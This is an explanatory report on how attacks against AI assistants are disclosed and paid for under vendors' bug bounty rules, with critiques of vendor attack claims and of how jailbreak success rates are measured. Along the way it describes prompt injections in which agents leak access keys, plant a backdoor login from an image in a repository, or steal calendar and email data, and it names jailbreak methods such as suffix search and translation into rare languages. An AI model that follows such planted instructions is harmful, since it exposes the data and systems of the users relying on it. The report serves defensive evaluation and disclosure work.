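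## How are findings reported, and who verifies them?

People who find a new attack on a commercial assistant usually tell the company privately first. The company's security staff then try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and decide whether to fix it, a process called triage. The finder may receive a payment, called a bug bounty, and normally waits to publish until the company has had time to act. A flaw in ordinary software may also get a CVE number, which identifies its entry in the public register of software flaws. Security programs use these entries to warn anyone who still runs an affected version.

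Reports of flaws in AI products don't always lead to a public advisory. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes three attacks by the researcher Aonan Guan on AI agents that work with code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Guan hid his instructions in text rather than images, and the agents leaked access keys. He reported the flaw in Anthropic's agent in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive keys. After learning that it could, the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100. GitHub first called the flaw in its agent a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number.

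A $100 payment looks odd for a flaw scored 9.4. It may reflect Anthropic's bounty terms of May 2026, which offer that amount for a report that leads the company to document a security risk. Anthropic updated its documentation after Guan's report.

The missing CVE numbers matter because people who stay on an old version of these agents may never learn that it is unsafe. A CVE number would be less useful for a model that runs only on the company's servers, since users have nothing to update. But flaws in software that involves a language model can receive CVE numbers. According to The Next Web, a program from Anthropic that connects AI models to code repositories had three CVE entries for flaws that let attackers insert backdoors.

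*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Companies that provide models did better, with 8% lacking a channel and about half mentioning AI.

### What the four companies accept

OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't conventional security flaws. Under the rules OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March, a prompt injection qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Words in a picture presumably count as text, but it's less clear whether OpenAI would accept computed pixel changes that contain no words.

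That programme excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks involving particular dangers. One offers rewards for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, if they get past OpenAI's biology safeguards. OpenAI has raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

Anthropic's public bounty also excludes jailbreaks and other problems in a model's answers. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The public bounty's terms don't list prompt injection as a category, but the payment to Guan shows that Anthropic accepts at least some reports of it.

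According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections, which Google asks people to report through the feedback tools in its products. But Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or steal a victim's data, whatever the method, so some prompt injections still qualify. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

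Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft rates an injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". Microsoft applies the same ratings to inputs altered to make a model misread them, and gives a changed image as an example.

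| Company and date of rules | Does the public bounty cover jailbreaks? | Does it cover injections? | Proof required | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | No; private programmes cover some | Yes, if a victim's agent leaks data or does harm | Attack works at least 50% of the time | No rule in the announcement |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | No; email and a private programme instead | Not mentioned, but Anthropic has paid for one | Detailed steps to reproduce | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
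| Google, October 2025 | No; feedback tools instead | Only through their effects, such as data theft | An effect on Google's list | After reasonable notice, under an earlier statement |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | Content issues go through a separate process | Yes, if they affect another user's security | Attack works on the latest version | In coordination with Microsoft |

Whether a report qualifies can also depend on the user's settings. Anthropic's Claude Code has a mode that accepts all edits automatically, and other software may then run the edited files. Anthropic holds the user who switched the mode on responsible for that. Microsoft likewise excludes some flaws that depend on how a user has configured a product. An attack like the calendar theft through Gemini CLI, which relied on Zapier's default of approving every action, could lead to a dispute over who was responsible for the setting.

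#### Reproducing an attack that works only sometimes

A model can answer the same input differently each time, so security staff may have to try an attack repeatedly to see it work. If it works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five tries give a 97% chance of seeing success from an attack that works half the time, while an attack that works once in a hundred tries requires about 300 tries for a 95% chance.

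Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes why the company's staff find some reports hard to verify. When an attack fails to reproduce, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack rarely works. Even a clear video may not be enough, because closely related models behave differently and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its other bounty programmes.

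OpenAI's 50% threshold reduces this work for its staff, but it also excludes attacks that could be dangerous. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, yet on a page visited by 1,000 people's agents, it would succeed about 200 times.

Microsoft asks people who report a finding to include the conversation's ID, which presumably lets its staff look up exactly what happened. They may still be unable to reproduce the result, but they can at least rule out a typing mistake.

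#### What finders may publish

Google asks for reasonable notice before publication and says "we buy bugs, not silence". Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a flaw that is already public, so a finder who publishes early can lose the reward. Anthropic supports the right to publish but wants to coordinate the timing.

People who join Anthropic's private programme for jailbreaks face much tighter rules. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. This could keep dangerous methods away from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the fix works.

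### Is a jailbreak a security flaw?

Developers often treat a jailbreak as a problem with the model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. A conventional flaw lets an attacker do something to someone else's data or computer, whereas in a jailbreak the user attacks only their own conversation. Google argues that this makes the effect on users hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it has difficulty deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

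OpenAI adds that some jailbreaks do little harm, such as those that get a model to be rude or to give information anyone could find with a search engine. These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons to exclude jailbreaks altogether.

A jailbreak may harm someone outside the conversation, such as a former partner whom the user gets help harassing. Piao and colleagues compared company policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most real incidents involved harmful content, while companies and researchers concentrated on technical weaknesses. Policies that addressed AI accepted reports of injections 71% of the time and reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time.

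Like jailbreaks, prompt injections are hard to fix because an attacker can rephrase them in endless ways, yet OpenAI and Microsoft pay for reports of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown with their biology programmes that they can define a serious jailbreak and set a reward for finding one. 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers models from several developers, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails.

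The developers' distinction makes sense for deciding which team handles a report, but it can also leave the finder with weaker promises. In its bounty terms, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days and not to sue people who follow the rules. It makes a similar legal promise in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, but lists adversarial testing of models among the exclusions. Although Anthropic invites people to send in jailbreaks in the same policy, someone who does so can't be certain that the legal promise applies.

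The attack on cancer scans fits these rules especially poorly. It is a prompt injection, but it only makes the model describe a scan falsely, without stealing data or taking over an account. OpenAI says it may reward other flaws that directly harm users, but only if it can take specific steps to fix them. A model's general tendency to follow writing in images may not meet that condition.

### A proposal for shared reporting

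*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system that would cover much more than conventional security flaws. The paper's 34 authors work in fields including machine learning, law, security and policy. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised the paper for a general audience that March.

In this system, companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give researchers a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to take legal action over good-faith work. A shared service would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Longpre and colleagues consider this urgent because a jailbreak that works on one company's model can also work on another's. At present, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' products to report it to each company separately. The finder may not know every affected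 company, since many products use someone else's model.

In a talk on the same proposal, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre praised the companies' own testers but argued that they can't cover everything a general-purpose system might do wrong. He also wanted people who find flaws to be paid, as in conventional security.

HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty programmes, backed the proposal in Cohen and Sherrets's *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. But they also co-wrote the proposal, so this isn't an independent endorsement. HackerOne's records now include a field for an AI safe harbour. The field was blank in Anthropic's May 2026 record, but that may simply mean nobody had filled it in.

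OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is a step towards what Longpre and colleagues propose, because it accepts problems that a traditional security programme would reject. It's unclear whether their proposal influenced it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft still have separate reporting rules and channels, and no shared service of the kind proposed seems to be operating.

### Five checks for a report

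Without a shared system, readers often learn about an attack from the people who found it and have to decide how much to believe. Five questions help:

- Do the researchers name the exact model version and the product?
- Do they count all their trials, including the failures?
- Can reviewers see the images, prompts and answers?
- Has the developer confirmed the finding?
- Has someone independent repeated it?

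A model's name alone often doesn't identify exactly which model was tested. Promptfoo's *Invisible Visual Prompt Injection*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, notes that the paper *Adversarial Prompt Injection Attack on Multimodal Large Language Models* lists Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 without saying which tier. "Claude 4.5" could mean Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which differ in price and ability.

The product matters just as much. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, gives further details of what appears to be the Ghostcommit test. Cursor and Antigravity leaked the secrets in all ten runs of each tool and model combination, including those with Gemini and GPT-5.5, while Claude Code refused in every run. The difference between the tools is very unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Code could still be vulnerable, since an attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times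 in a row.

A developer's confirmation is strong evidence of a flaw because developers have little reason to admit to one that doesn't exist. But a denial or silence is weak evidence against a finding. For example, GitHub couldn't reproduce Guan's attack at first but later paid him for reporting it. Confirmation can't replace a count of failures because it doesn't show how often an attack works.

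Few reports do well on all five questions. For instance, Trail of Bits's account of its image-shrinking attack omits model versions and the number of failures, but it does show that the attack is possible. A company that claims an attack is widespread or highly effective needs to provide more evidence.

### DeepKeep's InkJect

On 1 July 2026, DeepKeep (2026), a security company in Tel Aviv, announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker puts an image with a hidden instruction in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something using that repository, the model reads the image and follows the instruction. In DeepKeep's main example, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access.

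| Check | What DeepKeep states | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Version and product | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | The snapshots, the coding tool or API, and the test dates |
| Trials and failures | Success rates "varied across models" | The rates for each model and the number of trials |
| Materials | A description of one test | The images, the prompts and the models' full output |
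| Developer's confirmation | DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic | When it told them and how they replied |
| Independent repetition | DeepKeep's own team did the research | Any repetition by others |

The release links to DeepKeep's website, but a full technical report doesn't seem to be publicly available. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have replied in public. IT-Online's article on InkJect repeats the release almost word for word, so it adds no independent evidence.

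The biggest problem is that DeepKeep gives no success rates. It could truthfully call all four models "susceptible" whether the attack worked once in 200 tries on each model or every time. A company that uses the models to write code would need to respond very differently in those two cases.

DeepKeep's failure to name the coding tool is nearly as serious. A model needs software to fetch an image from a repository, and Ghostcommit showed that the choice of software can decide whether the attack works. DeepKeep's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is susceptible may therefore hold only in some tools.

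DeepKeep also overstates how new the attack is. It calls InkJect "a new class" of vulnerability and writes that little more than one academic paper has covered this kind of attack. But Riley Goodside hid nearly invisible instructions in a picture in October 2023, and Clusmann and colleagues published a study of faint text on cancer scans in 2025. Placing such an image in a code repository may have been new, though Ghostcommit's researchers published a similar attack only ten days later.

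Yossi Altevet, DeepKeep's chief technology officer, claims that the models would refuse the same attack in text but followed it in an image. This may be right for some instructions, but DeepKeep gives no results from a paired test, and Liu and colleagues' paired test of injections found the reverse. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), published by Meta, also reports that earlier image injections were much less effective than text at making leading commercial models do serious harm. It attributes this to the long and exact output that a harmful action may require, such as a correctly formatted tool command.

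DeepKeep may still have achieved the result it reports. Ghostcommit makes it quite plausible that an image in a repository could lead a coding agent to add a backdoor, and DeepKeep's claim that slanted text can get past an OCR scanner is also plausible. The release gives companies good reason to test their coding tools against images, but almost no information about how likely the attack is to succeed.

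Newer models have also replaced the ones DeepKeep tested. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a 20.0% chance that an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds within 15 attempts on a general prompt injection test, ten times the figure for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't specific to images, so they can't show whether InkJect still works. But they come with the model names and the number of attempts allowed, which DeepKeep could also have given.

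### Enkrypt AI's multimodal report

Enkrypt AI, another security company, published a report in May 2025 on two models from the French developer Mistral. Enkrypt AI's chief technology officer, Harshangi (2025), summarises the findings in *Multimodal AI at Risk*. He writes that the two models were 60 times more likely than models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times more likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral have since released newer models.

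Harshangi identifies the Mistral models fairly precisely, as Pixtral-Large (25.02) and Pixtral-12b. But he gives only ratios, without the number of trials or harmful answers. A 60-fold difference could mean rates of 0.1% and 6%, or 1% and 60%. Ratios are also unstable when the lower number is close to zero. If GPT-4o gave one harmful answer in 100 trials and Pixtral gave 60, a second harmful answer from GPT-4o would cut the ratio from 60 to 30.

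Harshangi attributes the results to "prompt injections buried within image files" rather than malicious text. If the testers were asking for the forbidden answers, most people would call these jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. He doesn't compare the images with the same requests in text, so his summary can't show that the images caused the harmful answers. He doesn't mention a reply from Mistral or say whether an independent team repeated the tests. The full report, which he links to, may describe the method. Outsiders could repeat part of the test because Mistral released Pixtral-12b for anyone to download.

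DeepKeep and Enkrypt AI both sell protection for AI systems, so alarming results are good advertising for them. DeepKeep's release ends with a list of its products, including a firewall for AI. This interest doesn't justify dismissing the findings, but it is a reason to ask for counts and materials. Developers benefit from publishing low attack success rates for their own models, so readers should ask them for the same details.

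### How much should researchers publish?

Publishing the exact images and prompts makes a finding much easier to check. Other researchers can repeat the test and look for mistakes, such as the one Chen and colleagues found in their own tile experiment. They can also find out whether a fix stops the whole attack or only the published example.

The same materials, such as Trail of Bits's free program, also help attackers who couldn't have designed the attack themselves. This danger lasts longest when the developer has no complete fix, as is usual with jailbreaks and injections.

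Publishing injections is easier to justify than publishing jailbreaks, because the potential victims can protect themselves. Someone who reads about the calendar theft can turn off Zapier's automatic approval. Guan's findings would have helped people who were still running old versions of the affected agents. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so warning users does little. The people who most need the exact wording are the developer and anyone checking the result.

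Some material should stay private even if it would be useful to reviewers. Enkrypt AI couldn't responsibly release answers about child sexual exploitation. Microsoft's security team doesn't accept reports that contain such content and directs people to other channels. Detailed answers about biological weapons raise a similar problem.

A reasonable compromise is for researchers to give the developer and a few independent reviewers everything, and to publish the model versions, the products, the number of trials and failures, how they judged success and a general description of the method. For an injection, they could publish the exact materials once the developer has fixed the product or has had a fair chance to. The public would still have to rely on the reviewers. But DeepKeep could have published InkJect's success rate on each model, and attackers would have learned little from it except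 which model was easiest to fool.

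## When can two attack success rates be compared?

If one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%, the first isn't necessarily better, because the two figures may measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They liken the problem to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. More people survive two years than three whichever drug they take, so a higher survival rate on the new drug is weak evidence that it works better.

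The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that both rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, such as the share of requests that succeed within ten tries. The second, "measurement validity", is that each rate measures its quantity accurately. Running more trials reduces the effect of chance but can't fix a failure of either condition.

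Two tests that use the same procedure can still give an unfair comparison. If a developer trained one model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing on that model as on others. Some fair comparisons also need different procedures. For example, to compare how a system handles toxic speech in English and French, a tester needs different questions but the same definition of toxic speech.

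### Turns, submissions and goals

The simplest mismatch between two attack success rates is a difference in denominator. The 14,448 jailbreaks in Gray Swan's image contest amount to 7.5% of turns but 35.0% of submissions, because there were about 4.7 turns for every submission. Croft describes the 7.5% as a share of "all attempts", but it is a share of turns.

If another test sent 1,000 single-message attacks and 200 succeeded, its 20% success rate would be almost three times the contest's rate per turn, but little more than half the contest's rate per submission (35.0%). The rate per submission is probably the fairer comparison, because a turn in the contest was often only one step of an attack. But players chose when to submit and may have held back conversations that were going badly, so the 35.0% could overstate how often the attacks they started worked.

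Neither figure is the share of goals that players reached. The contest's champion says he reached every goal, so his own success rate would be 100% if measured by goals. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading here because jailbreak studies usually report the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that worked.

### One try or many?

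An attack's reported success rate can depend heavily on the number of tries. If each try has a 5% chance of success (p) and the tester makes ten independent tries (K), the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One tester could therefore correctly report 5% and another 40% for the same attack on the same model.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a well-known 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a request. Generation Exploitation, the Huang team's own method, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. Huang's team reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded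 that their method was more effective.

GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring program then picked the most promising answer for the judge. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. GCG had produced 500 versions of its string for each request, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them and counted the attack on that request as successful if any worked.

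Changing how many tries each attack gets can even reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two text attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B. Rewriting repeatedly rephrases the request, while DeepInception wraps it in layers of science fiction. Rewriting's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one, but 50 points lower when both could generate five. For the second comparison, the team also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

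#### When the simple formula fails

Using the formula to convert published rates to the same number of tries introduces error, because requests differ in difficulty. With the picture cipher in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied on 13.5% of all tries. If every request had that same chance, about 52% would have succeeded at least once in five tries. The actual figure was 40.9%, probably because some requests succeeded repeatedly while others hardly ever did.

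Suppose, as an extreme case, that 20 out of 100 requests always succeed on one model and the rest never do, while on another model each try at any request has a 20% chance of success. With one try per request, both models have an attack success rate of 20%. With 49 tries, the rate is still 20% on the first model but almost 100% on the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated Huang's experiment with 49 answers under each setting. A single answer had about a 20% chance of success under almost all settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can produce at least one success over 49 tries.

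*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as varying between requests according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for modelling probabilities. For example, if the average chance is 5% and the curve's parameters are 1 and 19, the share of requests that have still not succeeded after N tries is 19/(19 + N). This means 34% have succeeded after ten tries and 84% after a hundred. The simple formula, which uses the same 5% chance for every request, gives 40% and 99.4%, so its error grows from 6 points to about 15.

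The attempts also have to be independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-identical prompts, independently varied prompts and attacks that adapt to earlier answers produce different curves. Ten nearly identical pictures may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. Anyone comparing two rates therefore needs to know how the tester generated the attempts as well as how many there were.

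#### Which count to use

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite rule and counts a request as broken only if all K tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all K succeed is pᴷ. An attack that works half the time would score 97% over five tries if one success is enough and 3% if all five must succeed.

The appropriate rule depends on the danger. A jailbreaker can keep asking and needs only one good answer, so the chance of at least one success is the natural measure. The rate per try is more informative when someone plants an instruction in a picture and may get only one chance with each victim, or when a doctor's assistant reads an altered cancer scan once. Requiring every try to succeed measures reliability, which matters to someone trying to reproduce an attack, but it would be a poor measure of safety.

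#### Asking the same question again

Because repeated tries are so effective, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a new jailbreak should have to outperform repeating the unaltered request. They tested this with 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but tried each unaltered request only once. Chu's team reported that 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B Chat.

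Chouldechova's team sent that model the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in Chu's comparison scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

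### Are the requests really forbidden?

A test that counts tries correctly can still measure the wrong thing if its requests aren't harmful. Chu's 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but those under "Adult Content" include a question about how to succeed on adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving enough detail for it to do so. Chu's team had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but an answer to an allowed question isn't a successful attack.

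This criticism also applies to the 83% success rate from plain repetition, which was measured on the same 160 requests. Some of those "successes" were probably harmless answers, so the 83% isn't the chance of getting Llama 2 to do something dangerous. The comparison with the other jailbreaks is less affected, because they were all tested on the same requests.

Success rates for different topics are also hard to compare, because a test may contain easier requests on one topic than on another. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with combinations of 272 harmful requests, different wordings and different images. Attacks generally succeeded more often on cyber abuse than on physical harm, and the researchers concluded that safety training covers topics unevenly. That may be true, but the requests about cyber abuse could also be milder or easier to disguise. The same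 caution applies to OpenAI's separate scores for hate and extremism.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most large tests use a program as the judge, and its mistakes can create a difference between two equally safe models. Let a be the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of real failures that it wrongly marks as successes. The rate that the test will report, on average, is:

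expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of the attacks on each of two systems really succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows the calculation for 100 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge finds | 38 (TPR 0.76) | 45 (TPR 0.90) |
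| Failures the judge marks as successes | 8 (FPR 0.16) | 15 (FPR 0.30) |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the only difference is the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Readers could not detect this from a study that reported only the judge's overall accuracy.

If researchers know both error rates for each system, they can correct the result by rearranging the formula: a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% for system B. To estimate the error rates, people have to check a sample of each system's answers by hand.

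#### How often do real judges get it wrong?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on text answers that people had already labelled. One set contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with outright refusals removed. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, classified 85.5% of them correctly, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful attacks were successful. These figures fit 55 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 18 missed successes.

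The judge's false alarms and missed successes partly cancelled out, so it would have reported a success rate of about 26% when the true rate was 22%. They wouldn't cancel on a safer model. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 2%, the judge would report about 13%, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. The figure might be lower in practice, because a safer model would probably refuse outright more often, and refusals are easier to judge. But a model that gives long, evasive answers could get a higher reported success rate than one that refuses in a single sentence, even if neither ever helps the attacker.

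JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the answer deals with each one. Its false positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9% on the two sets of answers. Its designers also created one of the sets, which might have favoured it there, but it came first on the other set too.

Results can differ between judges by far more than this. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a program that counts any answer without typical refusal phrases as a success. The rate was 2.7% with a judge based on the Qwen3 model, which also took into account how specific and convincing the answer was. The attack ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second.

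The team checked 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which should not count as a jailbreak. Models can also copy out a request shown in an image without answering it, so a judge that only looks for refusals is a poor choice for image tests.

The choice of judge can also change which commercial model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT. Anthropic has since replaced both models, but the reversal shows that a ranking may mean little if nobody has checked the judge on each model.

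#### Many tries and an imperfect judge

False alarms add up over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes, about 39% of requests that never succeed will appear to succeed at least once in 50 tries.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. Every request succeeded at least once by the refusal-phrase test, but half did according to the Qwen3 judge. The answers included incoherent and unrelated text. Llama 2 may well have given some harmful answers after first refusing, which would be a safety problem, but it's unclear how many without human labels. The 83% that Chouldechova's team got from plain repetition could be too high for the same reason, since high temperatures tend to produce stranger answers.

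### What images add

In an image test, an attack might have succeeded even without the picture. Gray Swan's reviewers considered whether an attack relied on the image when they judged it. *MMJailBench* measured this reliance by sending requests with different pictures and with none.

| Picture sent with the request | Attacks judged successful |
|---|---|
| None | 34.8% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| Blank | 37.0% |
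| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Authorization document | 47.7% |

Attacks with authorization documents succeeded 47.7% of the time, which measures the danger from the whole attack. The wording of the request succeeded 34.8% of the time without a picture, so the picture contributed about 13 points. Comparing one study's rate for the whole attack with another study's rate for the picture's contribution is meaningless. The oncology study, for example, subtracted the lesions that models missed without an attack, while PHANTOM counted every answer that its judge marked as harmful.

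#### Empty and confused answers

Researchers also have to decide how to count attacks where the model misreads the picture or returns nothing. Suppose that out of 100 attacks, 30 succeed, the model refuses 40, and the other 30 produce no usable answer. The success rate is 30% if the unusable answers count as failures, and 43% if the researchers leave them out.

*MMJailBench* reports success rates with and without answers that showed the model had misunderstood the request. When the request was in an image, 40.59% of attacks succeeded with those answers included and 42.34% with them excluded. The difference is small because only about 4% of answers to image requests were misunderstandings. For typed requests, the rates were 50.70% and 50.89%, so misunderstanding explains very little of the gap between text and images in this test. It explained much more in the picture riddles, where some models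 misunderstood about 70% of the time.

An attack success rate that includes cases where the model misunderstood the request shows how the current model would behave if attacked. A rate that excludes those cases is a better guide to whether the model refuses requests it understands. Empty answers may come from a filter outside the model, so leaving them out would be reasonable in a study of the model but would hide a working safeguard in a study of the whole assistant.

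#### The same file, but a different picture

Newer Claude models receive large images in more detail than older ones. If an attack works only on a newer model, the cause could be weaker safety training or more legible text in the image.

Two models' attack success rates may differ because one model reads text in images better than the other. A tester could check for this by first asking each model to copy out harmless text in the same format. If both copy it equally well, reading ability is unlikely to explain the result. Otherwise, the tester would have to enlarge the text for both models or report that the models differ in how well they read it.

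#### App or developer interface

Whether testers use a chatbot's website or its API can matter as much as which model they test. Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical text questions to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and to the closest matching models in the developers' APIs (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They sent each question five times, each time submitting it by both routes within seconds. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have successors.

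Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than through the websites. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both tested through the developer interface. The team tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding hidden instructions published online and changing the available settings, but this didn't reliably close the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which model answers on their websites, so some of the difference could come from different models.

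These tests covered knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, not jailbreaks or images, so the 3.4 points can't be used to correct attack success rates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that chat websites can have extra moderation filters, so even the direction could differ for attacks. Testers should therefore compare two assistants through their apps and two models through their developer interfaces.

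### Comparisons within a test and between tests

Attack success rates are usually safer to compare within one test than between two. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra, a prompt injection had a 27.0% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts. The chance was 20.0% in another test, which also covered Claude Opus 5. The model and the number of attempts were the same, so the 7-point difference presumably comes from the attacks, the safeguards or other conditions.

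The attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra in the first test and 2.0% for Opus 5 in the second. The difference between these rates isn't a sound measure of how much safer Opus 5 is. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol within OpenAI's test is more reasonable, although the attacks could still favour the newer model if people developed them against older ones.

PHANTOM also allows fairly good comparisons between most of its models, but the team didn't check how often the judge was wrong about each one. *MMJailBench* had human experts check its judge, GPT-5, whose verdicts gave an overall success rate only 0.3 percentage points higher than the experts' verdicts did. But GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest success rate, at 2.17%. The published check combines the models, so it could easily hide a tendency by GPT-5 to be too lenient towards its own answers.

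### What researchers should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring before they start, and compare only quantities that can support the conclusion they want to draw. Researchers should also check that answering the test requests would break the rules. They should report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack, and correct the results if those rates differ widely.

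Nguyen and colleagues add that competing attacks should get the same number of answers. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing both the rate per attempt and the rate over all attempts, with confidence intervals, and stating whether the tester stopped after a success. Saving every answer would also let someone else apply a better judge or count the tries differently. Chouldechova's team had to run new experiments for its paper because the records from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

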